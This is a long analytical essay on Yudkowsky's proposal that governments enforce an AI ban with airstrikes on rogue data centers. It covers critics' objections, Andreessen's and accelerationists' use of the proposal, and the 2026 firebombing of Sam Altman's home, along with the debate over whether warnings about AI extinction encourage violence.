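A critic of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay argued that Soviet and American leaders avoided nuclear war because both expected to lose it, whereas a leader who expects to win the AI race has every reason to cheat, even if that expectation is wrong. The critic also noted that uranium enrichment needs rare materials and large plants that give off telltale heat and radiation. AI training, by contrast, might move to ordinary servers in many places, and better algorithms keep reducing the computation it needs.

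MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement partly answers these objections. The agreement permits members to act against non-members but does not require them to. Members need credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, whereas the op-ed required only intelligence that a country "is building a GPU cluster." Except in emergencies, they must first exhaust alternatives such as trade restrictions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After a strike, the agreement's governing council reviews whether it was necessary and proportionate.

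The summary also cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter, under which the Security Council can authorize force against a threat to international peace. This answers the sovereignty objection better than Osirak does. Nearly every country belongs to the UN and has accepted the Council's authority, so a state that never signed an AI treaty could still face a lawful strike. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so Chapter VII could make a strike on a small country lawful but would not work against any of those five.

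The defenders therefore have good reason to say that a serious ban might need to be backed by force, and that using force against a small holdout could be legal. titotal's objection still holds after all of the redrafting, because it concerns a nuclear-armed state that won't join and won't stop. Nobody has shown how to make a threat of force against such a state believable without first persuading most of the world that Yudkowsky is right about AI.

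### Whether it was a "call for violence"

One forum commenter asked when the leaders of effective altruism would condemn Yudkowsky for calling for "state-sponsored terrorism." Others said that he had called for violence.

Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that it was hysterical to call a proposal for law and treaty "violence." In ordinary speech, he argued, someone who opposes violence doesn't mean that police should never use force. He said George Orwell and Robert Heinlein had taught him to admit that politics rests on force. People who defy a law go to jail, he wrote, and an effective treaty may bring sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people outright. He invited critics to argue that his treaty wasn't worth those harms.

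Yudkowsky's allies didn't all agree. Larks defended the op-ed by saying that the threat of violence is the foundation of basically all law. Another commenter, who admired Yudkowsky's frankness, pointed out that someone the police shoot legally is still dead, and that by Yudkowsky's usage the American bombing of Vietnam would count as nonviolent. Yudkowsky had also written that threatening such things and never having to do them is "not very morally distinct" from doing them, so the words "be willing to" gave him little defense.

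In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky defined lawful force as force that comes from a few known sources under rules people can learn, so that they can predict and avoid it. A government that hears a clear warning can avoid an airstrike by not building the cluster, though the technicians and cleaners at the site may have no say in that decision. But predictable force can still be illegal. A strike on a country that had not signed the proposed agreement, carried out without the Security Council's approval, could fit Yudkowsky's definition and still violate the UN Charter.

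An airstrike is violence by any normal meaning of the word, and Yudkowsky's critics are entitled to say so. But "call for violence" can mislead, because most people will picture a mob or a man with a bomb, acting now, when Yudkowsky asked governments to enforce a ban that doesn't yet exist. An opponent who writes that he would have governments bomb another country's data center, even at some risk of nuclear war, has described his position accurately and can call it violent, reckless or illegal. The sentence about airstrikes doesn't show that he wants people to attack AI companies, because he was proposing action by governments. Critics can also argue that the sentence inspires such attacks whatever he meant, but that claim needs evidence about the attackers.

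## How investors and accelerationists used the sentence against regulation

On June 6, 2023, ten weeks after the op-ed, Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that used the proposed airstrikes to argue against new restrictions on AI. Andreessen is one of Silicon Valley's best-known investors. He co-founded the web browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies. Later that month, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he told the technology analyst Ben Thompson that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington and Brussels, and he felt he couldn't let the demands for new laws go unanswered.

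### What Andreessen wrote

Andreessen's essay mentions airstrikes twice, first in the part on whether AI will kill everyone. He describes "true believers in killer AI," some of whom helped invent the technology, and writes that they want restrictions ranging from a ban on AI development to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war." By his account, they argue that because nobody can rule out a catastrophe, the world must take precautions that may require "large amounts of physical violence and death."

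He never names Yudkowsky, but he links to the op-ed and, further on, to the website of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Readers have to follow the first link to learn that the airstrike would be on a data center in a country outside the agreement. He writes only that some unnamed believers want to bomb data centers, though his word "military" makes clear that armed forces would do the bombing, which several early headlines did not.

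Andreessen describes Yudkowsky's position on nuclear war less accurately. Yudkowsky wanted allied countries to accept "some risk" of a nuclear exchange, but Andreessen lists nuclear war itself among the restrictions that people are arguing for. He also links to a post on the blog Mish Talk that calls its targets lunatics, but even that post's web address keeps the word "risk" in the phrase "willing to risk a global nuclear war."

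Andreessen goes further in the second mention, where he quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a total transformation of society is coming, and adds his own examples in brackets. Where the definition refers to dramatic events that believers think can change the world, he inserts "AI bans, airstrikes on datacenters, nuclear strikes on unregulated AI." The op-ed does not propose nuclear strikes, as Yudkowsky had made clear more than two months earlier. "Unregulated AI" could also describe nearly every AI system in the world in June 2023, while the op-ed's target was a large cluster built in defiance of a worldwide ban.

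Andreessen seems to have discussed the subject again that month on Lex Fridman's podcast. TwinMind's *Marc Andreessen*, a machine-written summary of the episode, lists airstrikes on data centers among the topics, but it is not a reliable source for his exact words.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen sorts supporters of AI regulation into two groups, using an old comparison from economics. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed drink was ruining society, while bootleggers benefited because they could sell illegal alcohol without legal competition. Andreessen's Baptists are people who believe AI could destroy humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out startups and open-source software, which anyone can download and modify.

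He argues that the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to end banks being "too big to fail," but by his account the big banks captured the law and grew much larger. So even if the Baptists are right about the danger, he writes, the bootleggers will use them as cover.

This is a reasonable worry about some kinds of regulation. If every developer needs an expensive license, Google can pay for it more easily than a company with ten employees. But the worry is a poor objection to the op-ed, because Yudkowsky wanted to shut down all the large clusters, with no exceptions, and the leading AI companies would have lost the most.

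Of the two policies, the essay's bootlegger argument therefore applies only to licensing, and its objection about airstrikes applies only to a worldwide ban. Neither applies to a law that required safety tests only from the largest developers, because the incumbents would bear the costs and enforcement would not require airstrikes. Used together, however, the two arguments can seem to rule out regulation in general.

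Andreessen adds that people who receive a salary or grants to "foster AI panic" are probably bootleggers too. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, replied that Andreessen never examines his own motives, although he will become much richer if AI succeeds. A financial interest doesn't make either Andreessen or a salaried researcher at a safety institute wrong about regulation.

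### One author's proposal and a movement's program

Jacobs also objected that Andreessen treated the views of Yudkowsky, one of the most extreme critics, as the critics' common position. Jacobs called Yudkowsky "scarcely a typical critic of AI." Jacobs himself disagreed with Yudkowsky, and wrote that he saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

The essay's wording partly supports Andreessen, because saying that people want restrictions "ranging from" one thing to another doesn't mean that they all want the most severe. But a few sentences later he refers to "these Baptists' position," in the singular, and says that it is "already calling for physical violence," without separating those who want milder restrictions. The group also includes the inventors he has just mentioned, and one of his links there is to a New York Times story about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who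 had left Google to speak about the dangers of AI but had not called for airstrikes.

Other public statements from that spring show that the op-ed was far from a shared program. The pause letter asked only for a six-month pause and, failing that, a government moratorium. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the statement's signatories included leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, along with senior executives at Google and Microsoft. These signatories were running large data centers and presumably opposed bombing them.

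Still, Andreessen had good reason to treat Yudkowsky as more than a lone extremist. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, one of the oldest organizations in AI safety, and helped start the blog that led to LessWrong, a forum where people had discussed the dangers of AI for years. TIME had given him a national audience. Several people on the Effective Altruism Forum defended his proposal on its merits, and MIRI later included military enforcement in a draft treaty. A critic may fairly ask other advocates of AI safety whether they agree with him, and criticize them if they won't answer.

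Critics could accurately have written that one of the AI safety movement's most influential figures wanted governments to enforce a worldwide ban with airstrikes, at some risk of nuclear war. That is damaging enough, and critics can't fairly claim to know what everyone else in the movement wanted.

### From precaution to bombing

Andreessen suggests that testing requirements, licensing laws and airstrikes all come from the same precautionary reasoning, and that this reasoning has no natural limit. If the lack of proof that AI is safe is enough to justify restricting it, then any amount of force might seem justified. He does not explain how a testing requirement or a licensing law would lead to airstrikes.

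The op-ed instead relies on Yudkowsky's belief that extinction was likely, not merely possible. He may have been badly overconfident, but his case for airstrikes depends on that confidence, and someone who is merely uncertain doesn't have the same reason to support them. A safety test that costs a company a few million dollars could be worthwhile even if the chance of disaster is very small. A strike that might start a nuclear war would have to reduce the risk far more to be justified, so people can consistently support the test and reject the strike.

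Nuclear energy shows that licensing and bombing can exist as separate policies. The United States licenses and inspects its own reactors, and some governments have bombed other countries' nuclear sites. Those governments acted because they feared that a particular government would get nuclear weapons, not as a later stage of licensing.

Andreessen's argument is stronger against a worldwide ban. Supporters of a ban have to decide what to do if a country refuses to join, because the ban may not last if they do nothing. Yudkowsky answered that question openly, and supporters who dislike his answer still have to give their own.

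Near the end of the essay, Andreessen makes a separate argument about domestic enforcement. He writes that AI is math and code, which are as easy to come by as air, unlike a rare material such as plutonium. Stopping it, he argues, would take a world government monitoring every computer and "jackbooted thugs in black helicopters seizing rogue GPUs." He gives no source for "rogue GPUs," but the phrase resembles the op-ed's "rogue datacenter." Replacing the data center with a chip makes enforcement sound much more intrusive, because a government looking for individual chips would have to search homes and offices, while a large cluster is an industrial site.

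His own remarks to Stratechery weaken the comparison with air. He joked about a hostile "baby AGI" that wants to take over the world but can't, because Nvidia has run out of chips. He also agreed that advanced chips have a supply chain that governments can try to control, and said "fair enough" to keeping China several years behind if that were possible. He doubted that export controls would work for long, but if they might delay China for a few years, AI is easier to restrict than air.

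Haldar develops the fear of surveillance further in *AI doomers will doom us*, an undated blog post that also starts with the op-ed. Haldar writes that Yudkowsky "blithely advocates airstriking datacenters" that might be training an AGI, even at the risk of a nuclear exchange. This paraphrase leaves out the treaty and the word "rogue." Haldar then argues that enforcement would require officials to look inside every data center and make manufacturers build chips that report what their owners are doing. Since someone could train an AI on ordinary processors, officials would have to watch those as well, then ban encryption, monitor chip factories and look for unusual electricity use. Haldar predicts that the agency in charge would eventually turn to other technologies.

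Some of these steps don't follow from the op-ed, which was concerned with large clusters. An ordinary office computer can't replace thousands of specialized chips. But Haldar's worry is more serious than it may look, because Yudkowsky's plan would lower the ceiling on computing power as training methods improved. The rules would then reach smaller and smaller machines. Yudkowsky did not say where that would stop or who would protect people's privacy.

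Haldar is less convincing on the motive for the strikes. He traces it to longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations matter enormously, and to an estimate that 10^58 minds could one day exist. He writes that a billion deaths would seem insignificant next to that number. But Yudkowsky argued in TIME that everyone now alive would die, and that argument doesn't depend on any view about the distant future.

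As an alternative, Haldar points to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits for research that combined DNA from different organisms. He says they did this without "airstriking labs" and without the government. He is right about the airstrikes, but the US National Institutes of Health issued official guidelines the following year. Haldar's other example is the control of nuclear weapons, which has involved treaties, inspections and an airstrike on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

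### The cult argument

Andreessen says that he would not normally question his opponents' motives, but will do so here because they are already calling for violence. He thus uses the airstrike proposal to justify the most personal part of the essay. He writes that AI risk "has developed into a cult," and mentions it alongside California groups such as the Peoples Temple, Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family, all known for mass death or murder. He warns that cults have trouble stopping short of violence.

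One of his links leads to a LessWrong post in which someone describes their experience in and around MIRI. Such accounts are some evidence of how a community treats its members and are worth reading for people considering joining, but they don't help settle whether a superintelligence would be dangerous or whether a treaty against building one would need military enforcement.

The definition of millenarianism also fits the op-ed badly. It describes a disaster that a devout group will survive or bring about, followed by a purified world in which believers are rewarded. Yudkowsky expected everyone to die, including himself. He wanted governments to prevent the disaster and asked them to try diplomacy and law before force. Many political movements believe that a catastrophe is coming and that the state must act, and some have turned out to be right.

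Jacobs concluded that Andreessen had answered the question of whether AI will kill us by shouting "YOU'RE IN A CULT." This is a little unfair, since Andreessen also argues that AI is a machine without billions of years of evolution behind it, so it has no more will to survive or to kill than a toaster has. He also asks what observation could prove the believers wrong, which is a good question for anyone who wants to risk a war. Yudkowsky replies to the first point that an AI could destroy people out of indifference. If Andreessen is right about machines, the strikes would kill people for nothing, which is a much stronger objection to the proposal than criticism of Yudkowsky's associates.

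### Accelerationists and the OpenAI board

Andreessen also supported effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose members want AI developed as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian engineer who used the pseudonym Beff Jezos, introduced it on Twitter in May 2022, ten months before the op-ed containing the airstrike sentence. Its name was a jab at effective altruism, and AI safety advocates were among its main adversaries.

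The accelerationists also had their own arguments. Dodds's article in The Independent, *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, describes a belief that the laws of physics favor whatever consumes the most energy, so humanity ought to spread to the stars and use ever more intelligence to get there. Verdon wrote that the only options were "acceleration or death." In October 2023, Andreessen called deaths "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but someone had stopped that AI from existing. Like the criticism of the airstrike proposal, this accuses advocates of caution of causing deaths, but by delaying medicine or safer cars rather than by bombing anyone.

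None of these statements uses the airstrike sentence. A declaration by Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, does not use it either. In the declaration, which The New Atlantis quotes, Bayeslord calls reliability engineering "valuable work" but adds that accelerationists want "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose."

The magazine's explanation of what accelerationists were reacting to in 2023 cites the pause letter and the May statement on extinction, but not the op-ed that proposed the airstrikes.

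On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Eight hours later, Christian Lewis, a young AI entrepreneur and e/acc supporter, wrote on X that "we really are at war now" and called the firing "the doomer terrorist opening salvo." Verdon wrote that nobody would trust doomers again, and Andreessen posted "E/Acc!" None of the three mentioned airstrikes or data centers in the posts Dodds quotes. Lewis may have had the op-ed in mind, but his words don't show it. By contrast, the engineer in Shapira's *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, a debate held after an attack on Altman's property in 2026, blamed Yudkowsky's wording directly.

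Lewis called it terrorism when a nonprofit's directors voted to replace its chief executive. The motive he assumed is also doubtful. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part, and that the directors mainly feared Altman was gathering power and escaping their oversight.

Later in the article, Dodds describes Yudkowsky's proposal as a worldwide ban "enforced by military action." This is Dodds's own background on the people whom accelerationists call doomers, and unlike Andreessen's essay, it makes clear that force would be used to enforce the ban. Someone who remembers the article loosely could still combine the two passages and conclude that Lewis was talking about bombing.

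### Fights over legislation

Andreessen's firm, a16z, has kept his essay in circulation. It lists the essay on its AI page beside "The Little Tech Agenda," which describes harmful government policies as the greatest threat to startups. In January 2026 the firm re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation about the essay and the case for open markets over regulation. So the essay, including its references to airstrikes and nuclear strikes, was still part of the firm's public case while legislators were debating AI bills.

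A brief search found no lobbying document, testimony or campaign material from 2024 to 2026 that used the airstrike sentence against a particular bill, but the search was far too limited to show that none exists.

### Ben Thompson and Anthropic

Thompson, who had told Andreessen in 2023 that he mostly agreed with him about AI, brought up the op-ed in March 2026 for a different purpose. Anthropic had refused to remove safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The US Defense Department responded by designating the company a supply chain risk.

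In his essay "Anthropic and Alignment," Thompson argued that if AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons, the government will not let a private company decide how to use it. The company must accept a subordinate position, he wrote, or the government will destroy it or remove its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The passage that Gruber (2026) quotes from the essay doesn't mention Yudkowsky, though in it Thompson observes that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea. Critics of the op-ed had raised the same difficulty about nuclear-armed holdouts. The journalist Nilay Patel called the passage a case for fascism, while Gruber read it as a case against rule by corporations.

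Thompson made the connection to the op-ed in an interview on the technology talk show TBPN. He complained that people in AI safety had failed to deal with "a world of guns," and said that Yudkowsky was "the one guy who's been honest about this," because of his TIME article about "potentially" bombing data centers "someday." Thompson left out the treaty and the word "rogue," but by saying "potentially" and "someday" he still described the bombing as conditional and in the future. He offered the description as praise.

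He wasn't using it against regulation either. In the same interview he said he wanted Congress to pass a law on digital surveillance, and stressed that he was predicting how governments would behave, not endorsing it. His example of how AI might lead to bombing was also the reverse of Andreessen's. He said that if the United States gained superpowerful AI and China did not, China's best move might be to destroy TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The bombing would then result from America winning the race, as Andreessen wanted, rather than from a treaty or precaution.

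On March 5, 2026, Andreessen's firm rebroadcast the interview on its own podcast, as a16z's *Ben Thompson* (2026), including the remark about Yudkowsky's honesty.

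## The charge that AI safety breeds violence

Five weeks after Andreessen's firm rebroadcast that interview, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who had written about human extinction by AI. Within days, opponents of AI safety argued that people like Yudkowsky had inspired him. The most prominent of them quoted something other than the airstrike sentence, even though the attack was an obvious occasion to bring it up.

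### The attack and the court case

FBI special agent Villalobos (2026) stated in a sworn affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* that at about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, 2026, Moreno-Gama threw a lit firebomb at two neighboring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. According to the affidavit, he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters at about 5:00 and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff reported that he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police found incendiary devices, kerosene, a lighter and a document on him. Nobody was hurt.

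The document has three parts. In the first, "Your Last Warning," Moreno-Gama apparently wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that if he was going to urge others to commit such crimes, he "must lead by example." He also listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The second part is about "our impending extinction." The third is a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself.

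Villalobos quotes nothing from the document about data centers, airstrikes or a treaty, though an affidavit like this includes only what a judge needs to approve an arrest. *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), a RealClearMarkets opinion article that blames doom rhetoric for the attack, reports that the document cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for his forecast that extremely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026 and his estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly." According to longform.social, Moreno-Gama's online posts also cited warnings from Elon Musk and Yudkowsky. So he had probably come across Yudkowsky's ideas, but none of these accounts mentions him citing the airstrike sentence.

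State prosecutors filed eight charges against him, including two counts of attempted murder. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, alleged that he had tried to kill both Altman and a security guard, and said the state charges carry 19 years to life. Federal prosecutors also charged him with attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs under federal law.

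The U.S. Attorney's Office announced the federal charges in a press release, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). In it, U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) quotes Missakian as saying authorities "will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism," with no condition. He may have put it that way at the news conference. If he didn't, the article left out his condition, much as retellings of the airstrike proposal had left out the treaty.

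Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5, Newsday (2026) reported. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* describes a dispute over his state of mind. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called him a young man with autism and a history of mental illness who seemed to have been in an "acute mental health crisis." Jenkins replied that there was no evidence of this. At a later hearing, which Courthouse News also covered, a prosecutor complained that most of a doctor's report was blacked out. Ward answered that Moreno-Gama had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis.

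*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that police were also trying to identify a young woman who they thought might have helped the suspect. She had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout.

The latest court report found in a search is ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), from July 8. By then the court had heard that Moreno-Gama's diagnosis qualified him for diversion, which lets some defendants get treatment instead of a trial, but the defense was not seeking it for now. Ward said Moreno-Gama had acute psychosis at the time of the attack. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19.

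Early on the Sunday after the firebombing, someone fired a gun near Altman's property, and police arrested two people. The San Francisco Standard reported that the home appeared to have been attacked a second time. The next morning, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated anyone was targeting his home. Much of the commentary from that week still refers to two attacks.

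### His 34 messages

The day after the firebombing, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, tweeted that Moreno-Gama was "an active PauseAI member." PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, replied in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, or about one every three weeks. He had no role in PauseAI and attended none of its events, so he was a member only of its chat server, which anyone can join.

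According to PauseAI, none of the suspect's messages explicitly called for violence, but its moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him about it. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* gives his alias on the server as "Butlerian Jihadist," after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. On December 3, 2025, he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He could have meant a protest or a firebombing, and readers who knew about the attack naturally assumed he meant a firebombing. After the attack, a PauseAI moderator began deleting his messages, which the group calls its standard practice with banned users, but stopped because investigators might need them.

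Moreno-Gama had also tried the forum of Stop AI, a smaller group. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's separate American organization, says she kicked Stop AI's founders out of PauseAI after they pushed for illegal civil disobedience. Stop AI says Moreno-Gama introduced himself on its forum, asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?", was told firmly that it would, and never posted there again. If that is right, he was thinking about violence months before the attack, and the activists he approached rejected it.

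### Who blamed AI safety, and what they quoted

Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, tweeted that the attack was "the logical outcome of 'If we build it everyone dies'" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*). He was misquoting the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He offered only the title as evidence and did not mention the op-ed or airstrikes.

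According to Gizmodo, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told the San Francisco Standard, without quoting anyone, that some of the public conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and that putting such ideas out there has consequences. He also said that doomers have a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity." Fortune (2026) printed a fuller quotation, in which Lehane also mocked people at the opposite extreme, who promise that everyone will soon live by the beach and paint watercolors.

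Weiss-Blatt made the charge in the most detail. She told Goldman that when Yudkowsky and others "keep insisting that human extinction is imminent," nobody should be surprised if someone is driven to extreme action. She named the book and said that apocalyptic talk can radicalize young, anxious followers "even without explicit calls for violence." She made a similar charge against Elmore, who she said never advocates violence but keeps "raising the stakes about doom."

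The Dossier newsletter article *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* comes closest to quoting the airstrike sentence, but doesn't. It gives the full titles of the TIME op-ed and the book, then asks what moral framework permits people who fear extinction to write only "strongly worded op-eds," even though the op-ed it had just named proposes military strikes. Either Dossier hadn't read that far, or it saw that the use of force by governments was a poor comparison for an attack by a man with a bottle.

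Critics did bring up the use of force in less prominent places. The engineer in Shapira's debate blamed Yudkowsky's wording. An X user called phrygian told Yudkowsky that he had "already talked about how it would be moral to nuke other countries" to stop superintelligence, repeating the old error that Yudkowsky proposed nuclear strikes. The AI blogger thezvi collected that post and many like it in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*.

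Krishnan, Weiss-Blatt and Dossier relied on the book or on the belief in extinction, and Lehane on a general complaint about doomers. One likely reason is that the book was newer and its title states its conclusion. The accusation is also broader. Yudkowsky could have answered a complaint about the airstrike sentence by explaining or rewording it, but not a complaint that he says AI will probably kill everyone. Shoshana Weissmann, another critic thezvi quotes, wrote that people promoting the idea of AI ending humanity were contributing to the violence and that "It has to stop." She did not discuss whether the idea was true.

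The accusation would also be hard to confine to AI safety advocates. According to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. If a firebombing is the logical outcome of believing that AI could kill everyone, Altman had spent a decade spreading the belief that led to the attack on his own house. Krishnan would presumably reject that conclusion, and he would be right to do so.

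### From belief to violence

These reactions draw on an argument that critics had been making since 2023. They argued that extinction would be worse than any other harm, so anyone who really expects AI companies to cause it must accept violence against those companies. Leading figures in AI safety condemn such violence, so the critics concluded that these figures are either insincere or hold a dangerous belief, however sincerely they condemn the violence that follows from it.

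Critics disagreed about whether the condemnations were sincere. João Camargo replied to one that nobody believed it, because assassinations would be "clearly justified" if AI leaders were likely to bring about extinction. Dossier accepted that the condemnations seemed sincere but thought they didn't help. It argued that many AI safety advocates are utilitarians, who judge an act by its total consequences, and that for a utilitarian even a modest chance of extinction could justify almost anything. It concluded that this produces an ideology with "no logical ceiling on justified action."

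The airstrike sentence seems to supply the hardest step in this argument, from believing in extinction to accepting violence. Critics who have only the book's title must infer that Yudkowsky would tolerate violence, but the op-ed lets them point out that he already does. He wanted governments to be ready to kill the people inside a foreign data center and to accept some risk of nuclear war, and a fire on top of a gate is minor by comparison. phrygian argued that Yudkowsky's only logical reason for avoiding smaller acts of violence was that they are less effective, so his views "justify violence of any kind."

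Even without phrygian's mistake about nuclear weapons, the inference doesn't work. Accepting a large harm for a particular purpose doesn't commit anyone to accepting smaller harms that don't serve it. A surgeon who will amputate a leg to stop gangrene has no reason to cut off a healthy finger. Yudkowsky's airstrike was meant to protect a working worldwide ban, and no such ban existed in April 2026.

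Still, Yudkowsky accepts some deliberate killing in the op-ed, so he can't answer his critics by saying that he rejects all of it. He has to explain why a government may use violence but Moreno-Gama may not.

### Why one attack would not stop AI

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which Yudkowsky published three days after the firebombing, is largely an attempt to do that. He first argues that unlawful violence could not save anyone. If Hassabis decided to close Google DeepMind, his employer would replace him. If one researcher died before making a discovery, another would make it a few months later. Shutting down 5% of AI research would not prevent 5% of the deaths, because the other 95% would still lead to superintelligence a little later. He asks critics whether a headline reporting his own arrest for attacking an AI company would convince them that nobody would ever build superintelligence.

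He compares the would-be attacker to a parent who responds to their child's cancer by killing puppies. Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, however certain the parent is about the diagnosis.

This is a good answer to Dossier's point about utilitarians. A utilitarian weighs the size of a harm by how much an act would change its probability. If a firebomb leaves the risk of extinction unchanged, it has no benefit, however terrible extinction would be. And because extinction would kill everyone, if the public backlash weakened the campaign for a treaty and raised the risk by even a tenth of a percentage point, the expected result would be about eight million deaths among people now alive.

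One commenter on the essay thought the comparison to killing puppies missed how an attacker reasons, since someone who attacks Altman probably thinks that he is speeding up the race and that removing him would gain time. Another suggested that an attacker might hope to frighten other executives. Unlike killing puppies, these plans have some connection to the goal. Yudkowsky's point about replacement is a fairly good reply to the first plan, since on his view a few months' delay would not prevent extinction. It is a weaker reply to the second, because the replacements could be frightened too. His case against intimidation depends on how the public and governments would react.

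He cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements reach their goals more often, especially where the police function. A commenter who had reviewed the research was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40% confident that violence backfires. Others were more skeptical. One argued that violent groups that win tend to conceal or justify their violence afterwards, and that few academics want to publish a paper showing that violence works. These doubts about the statistics are fair, but a campaign for an international treaty needs the cooperation of governments, which have a strong interest in not rewarding people who firebomb houses.

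The years after 1945 offer a simpler test of whether belief in a catastrophe leads to violence. Yudkowsky observes that many people then expected the spread of nuclear weapons to eventually kill their families. They worked on treaties rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity, because the danger was that every country had reason to acquire the weapons, and killing mine owners would not have changed that.

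### "It would not work" and "it is wrong"

Some critics were understandably unimpressed by Yudkowsky's objection to killing AI executives. If he objects because it would not work, he seems to be implying that he would support it if it did, which does not inspire much trust.

thezvi called this perhaps the worst argument of all. Nearly everyone already agrees that such violence is immoral, he wrote, so people spend their words on the part that isn't obvious. He also complained that the demands kept growing. Critics wanted advocates to say that violence is wrong as well as useless, and then to add that they would condemn it even if it worked. His own post met the demand anyway. Violence "would be immoral even if it were effective," he wrote, with no exceptions. (He does exempt the enforcement of law by the state.)

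Yudkowsky mentions that people who fear extinction may simply have morals, but says he won't dwell on it because some readers would find it unconvincing. He preferred to argue that violence would achieve nothing, because that argument works on everyone, including a person who has decided that the stakes override morality. That makes sense for an essay partly addressed to "impressionable young people" who might be considering an attack. If they have already decided to ignore the fact that murder is wrong, showing them that it would be futile might still stop them.

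That answers the charge of insincerity, but the critics have a better point about restraint that rests only on practical calculation, because people can miscalculate. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's view of the danger, has no other moral objection to killing, and believes that intimidation works would have no reason to avoid violence. At least one reader of the essay defended part of this reasoning, commenting that people with no legal recourse will act in self-defense, and that we should "neither expect nor hope" that sane people will refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. The comment doesn't recommend any attack, and others in the thread disagreed with it, but it shows that critics aren't imagining the inference from belief to violence.

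So the moral objection needs to stand on its own, as it does for thezvi and for PauseAI. Most people think some things are wrong to do to others even for a very good cause, and believing in a larger danger doesn't change that. Many people who judge acts by their consequences reach a similar rule because people convinced that they must kill to prevent a catastrophe have very often been mistaken. A firm rule against acting on that conviction therefore does better than case-by-case judgment. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's coauthor, put it briefly: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

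Camargo's reasoning would also apply to opponents of AI safety. Anyone who agrees with Andreessen that blocking life-saving AI is "a form of murder" should, by the same logic, think violence against regulators is justified. It would be unfair to conclude from that one sentence that Andreessen wants anyone to attack regulators, and AI safety advocates deserve the same fairness. The danger isn't purely hypothetical, since Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, reported that an investor had called for violence against him in the same period.

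### Lawful and unlawful force

Yudkowsky's essay addresses the difference between a government and a man with a firebomb. It opens with a line from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke, who said that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. As a child, Yudkowsky took this to mean that government is violence. He still thinks this is partly right, and admits that a bullet "doesn't make a smaller hole" when the shooter wears a uniform. But he now adds that people can avoid being shot by paying their taxes.

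He calls predictable, avoidable force of this kind lawful, though a law can meet that standard and still be terrible. He gives the example of a peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest. The rule is unjust, but the peasant can plan a life around it, which someone living among bandits can't do.

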